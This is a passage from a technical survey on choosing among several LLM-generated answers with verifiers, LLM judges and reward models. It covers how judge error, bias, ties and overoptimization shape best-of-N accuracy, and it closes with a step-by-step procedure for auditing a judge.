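Capture and harm both depend on how often the selector misjudges individual candidates. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured this dependence by making a perfect verifier worse in steps. A one-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The verifier compared each answer with the answer key, and Hou then reversed a chosen share of its verdicts at random.

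| How the system chose an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 0.772 |
| Verifier with 10% of verdicts reversed | 0.531 |
| Majority vote | 0.455 |
| Verifier with 30% of verdicts reversed | 0.287 |
| Verifier that checks only the format | 0.213 |
| Verifier with 50% of verdicts reversed | 0.211 |
| Single answer, no selection | 0.209 |

Reversing one verdict in ten removed 43% of the possible gain. Reversing three in ten removed 86% and left the verifier well below majority vote, which needs no verifier. The format-only verifier checked whether an answer had the required tags, which was almost no help in identifying correct answers.

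Verifier errors do the most damage on hard questions, where few candidates are right. If 16 of the 32 answers are right, a verifier with a 10% error rate accepts about 14 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and a random pick from these is right about 90% of the time. If only one answer is right, the verifier wrongly accepts about three others, and the pick is right only about a quarter of the time. Adding candidates also adds wrong answers that the verifier may accept.

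Because some questions are easier than others, one common measure of a judge overstates how much selection improves accuracy. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure verifier gain, and Song and colleagues call it the generation-verification gap. It is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In Hou's experiment, a verifier with a 10% error rate would accept about 19 right answers and 8 wrong ones out of every 100 generated, so about 70% of the accepted answers would be right. The system's actual accuracy was 53%, because most of the accepted answers come from easy questions but the system also has to answer the hard ones.

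Verifier gain is still useful for comparing judges. Lu and colleagues tested 144 pairs of models. In each pair, one model wrote up to ten answers, stopping when the other accepted one. Pairs with a higher verifier gain tended to improve more.

Lu and colleagues' comparison of tasks supports the claim that checkability matters. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, judges brought larger gains on mathematics problems, logic puzzles and sudoku than on questions about science, social science and common sense. All nine benchmarks could be graded automatically, so the difference can't come from some lacking objective answers. Like Song and colleagues, they suggest that a sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but that checking an answer to a knowledge question is no easier than answering it.

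LLM judges helped on mathematics in Lu and colleagues' study but lowered accuracy on Hu's mathematics problems. The choice of judge probably explains some of this difference. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the judge came from a different model family and almost none when strong reasoning models judged their own answers. These models often check their work while answering, so a second check adds little. They also tend to accept wrong solutions that resemble their own. One of Hu's two judges came from the same family as the generator, and the other was smaller.

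Hou's results are a limited guide to LLM judges because the reversed verdicts were random, whereas an LLM judge is likely to make the same mistake on many similar answers. If it misreads the question as the generator did, it may accept every wrong answer and reject the right ones, which is worse than random error at the same overall rate.

A verifier too unreliable for selection may still be good enough for training. Hou trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that the verifier accepted, and found that reversing 10% of the verdicts did not measurably hurt performance. Training averages over many verdicts, while selection depends on the few that decide which answer ranks first.

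### When the right answer is outnumbered

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an LLM judge has much to offer on questions that no program can check, contrary to what the evidence so far suggests. This much larger study used 16,278 multiple-choice questions on general academic subjects, science, medicine and multi-step reasoning, including some from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the candidate answers, and the researchers drew five sets of eight for each question, 81,390 sets in all. The same model then ranked the candidates in each set by reading their reasoning, without seeing which option each had chosen.

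Majority vote was right 63.82% of the time, and the judge's first choice was right 69.04% of the time. The judge's gain over the vote was 4.3 points on MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), 5.9 on GPQA, 7.9 on medical questions, 4.7 on Humanity's Last Exam and 10.6 on MuSR (reasoning puzzles told as stories). Almost three quarters of the questions came from MMLU-Pro, so the overall figures mostly reflect that benchmark.

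Whether the judge beat the vote depended on the share of candidates that were right. Ji and colleagues measured this share by generating at least 16 candidates for most questions and more for difficult ones. When some candidates were right but fewer than an eighth, the judge's first choice beat the vote by 6.02 points. It gained 7.87 points when between an eighth and five eighths were right. Above that, it lost 3.22 points, because the vote was already reliable and overriding it mostly risked replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. The judge's advantage also disappeared as the sets grew to 14 or 16 candidates.

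Combining votes with the judge's ranking worked best. In one version, the eight candidates get weights of 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1, from top-ranked to bottom, and the answer with the highest total wins. If two candidates are right and the other six agree on a wrong answer, the right answer wins 113 to 91 when its candidates rank first and second, but loses 100 to 104 when they rank first and third. This rule and two similar ones reached 70.82% to 70.95%, about 7 percentage points above the vote. Combining the two can select a right answer that most candidates missed, and does less harm than letting the judge decide alone when the majority is right.

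These gains appear to contradict Hu's result on GPQA-Diamond. The difference is partly due to the baseline, since Hu compared the judge with the first candidate, while Ji and colleagues compared it with majority vote. Against majority vote, Hu's same-family judge showed no net gain, as each method was right in ten cases where the other was wrong. The baseline therefore doesn't explain why Ji and colleagues found a gain of 5.9 points over majority vote and Hu found none.

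Differences between the candidates probably explain much of the rest. In Hu's experiment, all five candidates usually agreed. Ji and colleagues tried to get varied candidates by asking the model to consider a different option each time, though it could reject that option. This may explain why a single candidate was right only 42.53% of the time, over 20 points below the vote. Candidates like these leave a judge much more room for improvement than ordinary sampling might. The two studies also used different models, prompts and subsets of GPQA. Both results fit the formula, but neither is enough to predict what a judge would gain on GPQA with another generator.

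The judge was also least reliable where right answers were rarest. When very few candidates were right, it ranked right ones above wrong ones less than half the time. Its ranking improved quickly as right answers became more common, reaching half of its eventual rise above chance when about 15% of candidates were right, or about 29% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The pattern held even when the judge always saw two right candidates and six wrong ones, so seeing fewer right answers doesn't fully explain its errors. Questions where right answers are rare seem to produce wrong reasoning that is hard to tell from right reasoning.

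Letting models discuss their answers was a poor substitute for selecting well. On 2,450 medical questions, a single answer was right 39.88% of the time and a vote among five answers was right 41.06%. In a committee, five copies of the model read one another's answers, revised their own and passed everything to a final judge. This reached 42.20% but used more than twice as many tokens as the vote. At least one of the initial answers was right 13 to 14 points more often. When the most common initial answer was wrong but a less common one was right, the committee chose the popular wrong answer 73% of the time.

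An LLM judge can also lower accuracy when it tries to rescue correct minority answers. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. They split two to one on 686, and the dissenter was right on 175 of these, so choosing the right side every time would have raised accuracy 10 points above the majority vote. An LLM judge that read the debates recovered more of these 175 answers than the paper's own method, a small classifier trained on features of the debates. But the judge also overturned so many correct majorities that accuracy fell below the vote. The classifier overturned fewer votes, and its correct reversals outnumbered its harmful ones by about four to one. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports a much smaller test, on 30 questions that required combining facts from several documents, in which a judge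 did worse than taking the first candidate.

A judge that beats majority vote by a wide margin may be working out the answer itself rather than selecting well. Ji and colleagues had DeepSeek rank sets of 16 candidate answers from another model, Mimo v2.5. With Mimo's reasoning turned off, majority vote was right 20.28% of the time and DeepSeek's first choice 57.73% of the time. With Mimo's reasoning turned on, the figures were 61.83% and 64.79%. DeepSeek's own reasoning was on in both cases, so much of the 37-point gain in the first may reflect a stronger model solving questions that a weaker one couldn't.

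Another of their tests gave a similar result. On 713 sets of candidates in which wrong answers outnumbered right ones, the judge ranked a right candidate above a wrong one 68.4% of the time when it saw the answers and reasoning, and 65.4% when it saw only the answers. The reasoning did affect its rankings, since their accuracy fell to about chance when the researchers swapped the reasoning between candidates.

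*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) raises the same problem for questions about videos, where the weakest of five judges gained the most from seeing the candidates. A developer can test for this by having the judge answer the questions without candidates. If it does as well that way, the system could skip generating candidates and use the judge's own answer.

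## Setting the number of candidates when the judge makes mistakes

As the number of candidates grows, accuracy may keep rising, level off or fall, depending on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Random mistakes can at worst reduce accuracy to that of a randomly chosen candidate. Accuracy falls below that level only if the judge prefers worse answers, at least among those it scores highest.

### Accepting or rejecting candidates

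Take a single question and a judge that accepts or rejects each candidate. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, t the chance that the judge accepts a correct candidate (the true-positive rate), and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one (the false-positive rate). The judge sees a correct candidate and accepts it with probability pt. It sees a wrong one and accepts it with probability (1 − p)f. If the system returns one of the accepted candidates at random, then

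accuracy among accepted answers = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 30% of candidates are correct. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones raises accuracy to 0.27 ÷ 0.305, or 88.5%. If it accepted 60% of wrong answers instead, accuracy would be 39%. A judge that accepts 50% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones lowers accuracy from 30% to 23%. Selection helps when the judge accepts a larger share of correct answers (t) than of wrong ones (f), and hurts when t is smaller than f.

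More candidates can't raise accuracy above this level, because every accepted answer is equally likely to be wrong. They only make the judge more likely to accept at least one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of returning a correct answer is this accuracy multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the judge accepts a given candidate. The table applies this formula to the three judges, still with 30% of candidates correct.

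| Candidates | Coverage (%) | t = 0.9, f = 0.05 (%) | t = 0.9, f = 0.6 (%) | t = 0.5, f = 0.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 27 | 27 | 15 |
| 2 | 51 | 46 | 35 | 20 |
| 4 | 76 | 68 | 39 | 23 |
| 8 | 94 | 84 | 39 | 23 |
| 16 | 99.7 | 88 | 39 | 23 |

With one candidate, even the best of these judges makes results worse, because the system returns nothing when the judge rejects a correct answer. Iyengar found that when an agent made one attempt to fix each software issue, discarding patches that an LLM judge rated below 0.5 cut the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. Returning the rejected patches would avoid this loss.

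The values in each column never fall as candidates are added. This is true of every question, so it is also true of the average over any mixture of questions, and a decline must have some other cause.

### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

A penalty for wrong answers can make it best to generate only a few candidates. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), models wrote programs until one passed the original HumanEval tests or they reached a limit on attempts. A passing program counted as correct if it also passed the larger set of tests in HumanEval+. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost points, and finding no passing program scored zero. The best limit was often below ten, even though the score ignored computation. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best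 limit was five or fewer for all four of the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models shown.

Later attempts are riskier because they mostly go to hard problems. Stroebl and colleagues modeled Llama 3.1 8B as facing 58% easy problems, where each attempt is right 87% of the time, and 42% hard ones, where each is right 13% of the time. In the model, the tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Under these assumptions, a program that passes on the first attempt is right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for one that first passes on the second attempt and 42% for one that first passes on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

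The decline therefore depends on the penalty as well as the tests. Without a penalty, further attempts never lowered the score. Stroebl and colleagues also found that the risk grew much more slowly for some models, including Code Llama. For these models, many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was small.

The paper's other main result holds even without a penalty. If a strong model's single answer is more likely to be correct than a weak model's accepted answer, the weak model can't match the strong model's accuracy, however many attempts it makes. Several models couldn't match GPT-4o for this reason.

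The accuracy of a set of tests also depends on which model wrote the answers. Iyengar found that the HumanEval tests passed about 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues instead measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, and found it was higher for weak models. Both results can hold because weak models write more wrong programs. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the share is about 12%. A developer who switches to a stronger model should measure f again, because its rarer mistakes may be harder to catch.

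### Choosing the highest score

To see what best-of-N gains when the judge gives scores instead of verdicts, suppose that true quality and judge score follow a joint normal distribution among the candidates for one prompt. A candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average then has a quality that is, on average, z times the correlation above average, again in standard deviations. The correlation here is the within-prompt correlation, which measures how well the judge's scores track quality among answers to the same prompt. The highest of N scores is on average m(N) standard deviations above the mean, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. So

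expected gain over a random candidate = correlation × spread in quality × m(N)

The table shows the gain when quality has a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Candidates | m(N) | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | +2.8 | +1.1 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 8 | 1.42 | +7.1 | +2.8 | 0 | −2.8 |
| 64 | 2.34 | +11.7 | +4.7 | 0 | −4.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +16.2 | +6.5 | 0 | −6.5 |

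For large N, m(N) grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so each additional candidate adds less than the one before. If the spread in candidate quality is small, even an excellent judge improves the result only a little.

Noise alone can't make selection worse than a random pick. If a score is quality plus an independent random error, a better answer is at least as likely to win as a worse one with the same error distribution. More noise moves the correlation between score and quality toward zero but never below it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when quality and error are both normally distributed, the share of a score advantage that reflects quality is, on average, the variance of quality divided by the total variance. With equal variances, half of the winner's lead reflects quality on average, so a higher score still means a better answer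 on average.

Noise that occasionally produces extreme scores can still erase a gain as N grows. Suppose a fault gives one answer in 100 a perfect score regardless of its quality. This seldom matters with five candidates, but with 500 the system will nearly always return an answer with a faulty score. Accuracy would rise at first and then fall back to that of a random candidate.

A judge that is merely weak can also lower a system's accuracy if the alternative is better than a random candidate. Suppose the greedy answer is 5 points better than a random one, and quality again has a standard deviation of 10 points. Matching the greedy answer takes four candidates if the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and about 100 if the correlation is 0.2. Majority vote can be an even stronger baseline, which is why Hou's verifier with 30% of its verdicts reversed beat a single answer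 but lost to the vote.

### Preferences that reverse the gain

For selection to do worse than a random pick, the judge's errors must be related to quality. A bias toward longer answers is the best-known example. Suppose a judge's score is a weighted sum of quality and length, both measured in standard deviations, and that longer answers to a prompt tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.3 between length and quality. If the judge puts a weight of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on length, its scores still correlate with quality at 0.97. If the weights are swapped, the correlation is about −0.05, and selection does slightly worse than a random pick.

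If length had no relation to quality, the judge with the larger weight on length would still have a correlation of 0.24. A preference for something irrelevant removes much of the possible gain but doesn't turn it into a loss. Unlike noise, the preference can't be removed by asking the same judge again.

A judge's preference can also be right on average but wrong at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where the longer ones were better. Choosing among many candidates with this model favors the longest answers, even if the extra length no longer helps. They had seen models trained this way write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

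Confident wording and a resemblance to the judge's own style can mislead the judge in the same way. A confident answer may often be correct, but a model that has misread a question can be just as confident as one that hasn't. A judge may also favor reasoning that resembles its own, even when that reasoning repeats its own mistakes. This kind of reversal occurred in Hariri and colleagues' test, where choosing by the model's own token probabilities did worse than a single answer.

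These preferences probably have more influence when the judge can't check the answers. If it can run a program or follow a calculation, correctness can account for most of the difference between scores. When it has little evidence of which answer is right, more of the difference must come from length, tone and style. In the example above, the weight on quality would fall from 0.8 toward 0.2. A preference for length may do no harm, though, on an open-ended task where thorough answers are better.

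### When wrong answers get the top scores

A judge can rank right answers above wrong ones most of the time and still fail with many candidates. Best-of-N returns a right answer only if the best-scoring right candidate beats the best-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that this makes the spread of scores important. If wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, a large enough set of them will include one with a very high score. For normally distributed scores, wrong answers catch up at roughly

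N = exp((difference in average score)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviation)²))

Suppose right answers score one point higher than wrong ones on average, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the top wrong score matches the top right score at about 7 candidates. If it is 1.25, this happens at about 3,000. The formula is an approximation for large N, so the figure of 7 is very rough.

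Four patterns are possible, depending on how the judge does in ordinary pairs and among its top scores.

| | Right answers dominate the top scores | Wrong answers dominate the top scores |
|---|---|---|
| The judge usually scores a right answer above a wrong one | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| The judge usually scores a wrong answer above a right one | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls |

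A pairwise test on typical answers can't tell the two patterns in the top row apart, because both judges would pass it.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory with six reward models on mathematics, formal proof and code, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some cases accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, even though these tasks all have definite answers. The reward models had to choose without running a program or a proof checker.

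They also propose a stopping rule that doesn't need an answer key. A program fits two normal distributions to the scores so far, treats the higher-scoring group as the right answers, and stops once N reaches the estimated crossover. On problems where accuracy eventually fell, the rule beat ordinary best-of-N and used fewer candidates, but it didn't improve accuracy on the other problems. The rule can fail if wrong answers have the higher average score, because the program will treat them as the right ones.

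A similar reversal can occur when answers are estimates that vary in accuracy, rather than right or wrong. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) analyzes a system that predicts a number and a judge that gives higher scores to predictions closer to its own target. Suppose the true value is 10, the predictions average 8 with a standard deviation of 2, and the judge's target is 13. A single prediction has an average squared error of 8. If the judge picks the prediction closest to 13 from a set of four, its choice is typically around 10, and the average squared error falls to about 2. With thousands of predictions, its choice is almost exactly 13, and the squared error rises to about 9.

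In Halder and Pehlevan's model, error keeps falling with more samples if the judge's target is close enough to the truth. If the target is too far from the truth, error grows once the number of samples passes a best value. The system can reduce this error by choosing an answer at random, with better chances for higher scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring answer. Halder and Pehlevan tested this with Llama-3-8B answering grade-school math problems and Mistral-7B scoring the answers. They found both a best number of samples and a best amount of randomness, as the theory predicts. Both language models are old and small, so the test supports the general pattern but not any particular number for current systems.

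### How fast overoptimization sets in

Researchers use the term overoptimization for selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality falls. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of human opinion. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used them to choose among as many as 60,000 answers, and had the large model score the winners. For best-of-N, the gain in true quality followed

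gain = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how much the reward model's errors later lower it. Both d and m(N) grow roughly as the square root of ln N, so the α term behaves like the correlation model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β.

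The formula implies that the gain from selection declines slowly after its peak. If the gain peaks at 100 candidates, 92% of that peak gain should remain at 1,000 candidates and 56% at 60,000. Selection would do no better than a random pick at about five million candidates. With the number of candidates most systems use, overoptimization of this kind would therefore waste computation but not make answers worse than a random pick.

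*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of data used to train the reward model. In its theory, the best achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of ln M and d², where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Adding candidates helps only until the system has used what the reward model learned from those comparisons. After that, adding more mostly selects for the reward model's errors.

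To test this, they trained reward models on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and chose the best N for each, up to 8,192 candidates. The prompts came from a public chat arena and covered many topics, including code and mathematics. Peak gain closely followed the square root of ln M, which grows by only 40% when M grows 500-fold, so the extra data improved the gain modestly. For the smallest reward model, a formula using ln M itself fitted about as well.

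Both studies used a large reward model to define true quality. Human opinions are less consistent, and a reward model may share more errors with another model than with people, so the decline could begin earlier in practice. An LLM judge that works from a prompt also has no obvious value of M. Even so, a judge's knowledge of the task limits how many candidates are worth generating.

### Judging the same answers again

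Asking a judge several times and averaging the scores reduces noise but not bias. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, the judge's consistent bias has a variance of 1, the noise in one judgment has a variance of 2, and all three are independent. With a single judgment, the correlation between score and quality is 1 ÷ √4, or 0.50. Averaging four judgments cuts the noise variance to 0.5 and raises the correlation to 0.63. Unlimited judgments would raise it only to 0.71.

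Buvanesh and colleagues measured how much repeating the scoring can reduce a judge's error. Two open models each wrote 128 answers to problems in mathematics, code and puzzles. The models then scored their own answers over repeated rounds of SCORPIO, the researchers' method of scoring answers in shuffled groups of four. For each pair of one right and one wrong answer, the researchers estimated how often the final scores failed to put the right one ahead. If this happens a share q of the time, they count q² as bias and q(1 − q) as noise. For example, a pair that goes wrong 90% of the time contributes 0.81 in bias and 0.09 in noise.

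With more rounds, the ranking of each pair settled into the order the judge usually gave, whether or not that order was right. Between 10 and 20 rounds, noise fell by 19% to 28%, while bias changed by at most 8%. Bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error after 20 rounds, and Buvanesh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that it would make up 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds. The accuracy of the chosen answers leveled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage. When a larger commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose among eight attempts at command-line tasks, accuracy leveled off about 9 points below coverage.

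Bias in this sense includes any mistake that the judge makes consistently. One problem asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. Of the 128 answers, 67 assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1 and gave 576, while 45 gave the correct answer, 1/576. When the judge scored one of the wrong solutions alone, it gave 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 attempts, so repeating the scoring would not have removed the error. When it scored the same solution in groups of four, it gave that solution 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 attempts, because it could compare the conflicting answers.

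Changing the judge can also help. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's answers, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on mathematics problems and from 57.0% to 71.6% on code problems. GPT-OSS-20B is a stronger model, so some of this gain may come from its ability to solve the problems itself. Another judge, Gemma-4-E4B, had about as much bias as Qwen on the code problems, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs. Combining judges with different biases might therefore cancel some of their errors.

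Bias does further damage in methods that merge candidates into new answers. When Buvanesh and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 8 to 128 in one such method, accuracy on code fell by 6 points. On one problem, 5.8% of the first answers contained calls to outside tools, which the benchmark didn't allow. The model kept copying this mistake, and after repeated merging, 40% of answers contained it. Keeping only the better-scoring half after each round reversed the decline in accuracy.

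All of these tasks had right answers, so the study can't show whether bias is larger on open-ended tasks. It does show that a judge with no tests to run can be substantially biased even in mathematics and code.

Polling different judges doesn't necessarily help either. Iyengar shows that when judges accept or reject answers, using the majority of several verdicts instead of one lowers accuracy among accepted answers if it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Iyengar compared one verdict with the majority of nine, picking one of eight LLM judges at random for each verdict.

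| | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of right answers | ×1.03 | ×1.07 |
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | ×1.05 | ×0.75 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, so more verdicts mostly repeated the error. The judges' mistakes on GPQA were less widely shared. Yet accuracy was much higher on MATH-500, at about 81%, than on GPQA, where it was 46% to 49% with a single verdict. Extra verdicts can therefore add little even in a subject where judges are more accurate.

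### Dividing a budget between candidates and judgments

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more candidates and more careful judging. The table continues the example with a quality variance of 1, a bias variance of 1 and a noise variance of 2. It shows the expected gain in standard deviations of quality, assuming that writing a candidate costs the same as judging one.

| Total model calls | One judgment per candidate | Three judgments per candidate | Seven judgments per candidate |
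|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.71 (8 candidates) | 0.63 (4) | 0.37 (2) |
| 32 | 0.88 (16) | 0.87 (8) | 0.68 (4) |
| 64 | 1.03 (32) | 1.08 (16) | 0.94 (8) |

With a small budget, judging more candidates once each works better than judging fewer candidates repeatedly. With 64 calls, judging half as many candidates three times each is slightly better. Repeated judging would become worthwhile at a smaller budget if the judge were noisier, but it would not help if the judge's errors were all bias.

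Real problems also differ in difficulty, which makes it easy to overestimate the value of more attempts. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B solved a set of mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage of 96%. Measured coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model also helped less than expected, because it tended to fail on the same problems. For one pair, the predicted gain was 5 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6.

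Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates these quantities from a small set of problems with known answers, then predicts which combination of models, candidates and judgments will work best within the budget. On new problems, the best version of the method for each setting came within 0.02 to 0.65 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Always using a single judgment was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA. Always using nine judgments lost 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA.

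How strict the judge should be also depends on the number of candidates. For the agent that fixes software issues, SPLIT used no judge with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. If the agent makes only one attempt, rejecting a correct patch leaves nothing to return. The judge can be stricter when there are many attempts because the agent will probably produce another correct patch.

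If the system picks at random among accepted answers, it can stop as soon as the judge accepts one, since more candidates wouldn't make the result more accurate. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the budget with almost no change in accuracy. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised accuracy by about half a point.

Picking the highest-scoring answer can be better or worse than picking among accepted answers, depending on how reliable the top scores are. Iyengar tested a score that combined many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest combined score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when choosing among answers that the judges accepted. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, worse than using a single judge's verdict.

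## Testing the judge on the choice it will have to make

Developers usually validate a judge by having it score many answers and checking how closely the scores follow ratings they trust. A judge can do well on this check and still select poorly. Some questions get better answers than others, and a judge whose scores reflect this difference will follow the ratings well, even if its choices among answers to the same question are close to random. A more useful test has the judge choose among several answers to one question, as it will in the finished system.

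### The audit, step by step

1. Draw candidates from the system as it will run, with the same model, the same settings and the same number of candidates per prompt.
2. Obtain trustworthy labels for every candidate, such as the results of hidden tests, an answer key, or ratings from several qualified people.
3. Have the judge score or compare the candidates exactly as it will in use, including the rule for breaking ties.
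4. Compute the four measures in the table below.
5. Compare the judge's picks with a random pick, with the baseline answer and, where answers are short enough to match, with majority vote.

| Measure | How to compute it | Random pick from four | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation | Subtract each prompt's average from the judge's scores and from the labels, then correlate what is left | 0 | 1 |
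| Tie rate | Share of pairs of candidates for the same prompt that get equal scores | – | Only true ties |
| Top-1 accuracy | Share of prompts on which the judge picks the best candidate | 25% | 100% |
| Recovery | (Judge's average quality − random average) ÷ (best possible average − random average) | 0% | 100% |

When several candidates share the top score, the system picks one of them at random, and the audit should count the average result.

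Recovery above zero means only that the judge beats a random pick. The same scale can measure other ways of choosing an answer. In Hariri and colleagues' experiment on competition mathematics, majority vote recovered 17% of the possible gain, so a judge with a recovery of 15% would have done worse than majority vote. On the JETTS benchmark, the greedy answer has a recovery of about 16%.

### Four candidates and a tie

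*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives the example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system gets 0.74 on average instead of 0.90. If the judge can tell only that the last one is worse, the average rises to 0.76.

| Candidate | True quality | Judge's score | Chance of selection |
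|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 85 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.70 | 85 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.69 | 85 | 1/3 |
| D | 0.68 | 80 | 0 |

Three of the six pairs are ties, so the tie rate is 50%. Top-1 accuracy is 33%. The average quality of the pick is 0.763, compared with 0.7425 for a random pick, so recovery is 0.021 ÷ 0.1575, or 13%. The within-prompt correlation of 0.40 makes the judge look better than its 13% recovery does. If the judge had given candidate A one more point, recovery would have been 100%.

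If we add a harder prompt on which each of the four candidates is worse by 0.60, and the judge gives all of them 40, the correlation between score and quality across the eight answers is 0.96, because the judge scores the answers to the harder prompt lower. But the within-prompt correlation is 0.28, the tie rate is 75%, top-1 accuracy is 29% and recovery is 7%.

### Agreement between prompts and within them

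Landesberg found the same pattern on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous LLMs. Each prompt had four ordinary responses. Two came from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The main analysis left out a fifth response that was deliberately bad. The judge scored each response from 0 to 100.

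The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels was 0.47 overall, which many teams would accept, but 0.27 within prompts. The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, and recovered 21.0% of the possible gain.

The cause is that most of the variation lay between prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. If someone asks for today's news and none of the models can look it up, all four responses will be poor, and a judge can see that without being able to rank them. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the two kinds of agreement:

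overall correlation = between-prompt correlation × √(0.74 × 0.81) + within-prompt correlation × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The second term is 0.27 × 0.22, or 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts got good responses, which is useless for selection. With the same variance shares, a judge that ranked responses within each prompt at random would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and one that ranked them perfectly would reach only 0.63.

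Ties also made it harder for the judge to pick a response. It used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs, while the labels tied on 16%. On nearly every prompt, at least two responses shared the top score. When the judge scored two responses differently, it agreed with the labels about 68% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers that agreement to 55%.

Landesberg repeated the comparison in other settings.

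| Setting | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary responses, 5,000 prompts | 0.47 | 0.27 | 21.0% |
| The same prompts with the bad response added | 0.82 | – | 67.2% |
| Mathematics with right-or-wrong labels, 512 problems | 0.38 | 0.30 | 30% |
| Four fresh answers from one model, 24 prompts | 0.70 | 0.29 | 2.2% |

Adding one obviously bad response more than tripled recovery, although the judge was no better at ranking the other four. An audit should therefore leave out candidates that the deployed system would rarely produce.

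The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation persisted in mathematics, where the labels are objective. The gap was smaller there because only 30% of the variance in the labels lay between problems. Recovery was still low, which fits the earlier evidence that a judge doesn't benefit from a task having a right answer if it can't check whether an answer is right.

The last row is closest to how most systems use best-of-N, since all the candidates came from one model. It has the second-highest overall correlation and by far the lowest recovery. But with only 24 prompts, a few different picks would have changed the recovery figure a lot, so this is only a warning that high correlation may not mean high recovery.

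An audit needs many more prompts than that. When Landesberg estimated recovery in the main study using labels for only about 500 of the 5,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval was 17% to 29%, compared with 19% to 23% using all the labels. By the usual square-root rule, 100 prompts would give a margin of about 13 points either way, which is enough to tell a very good judge from a useless one but not to choose between two similar judges.

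### How much correlation is enough

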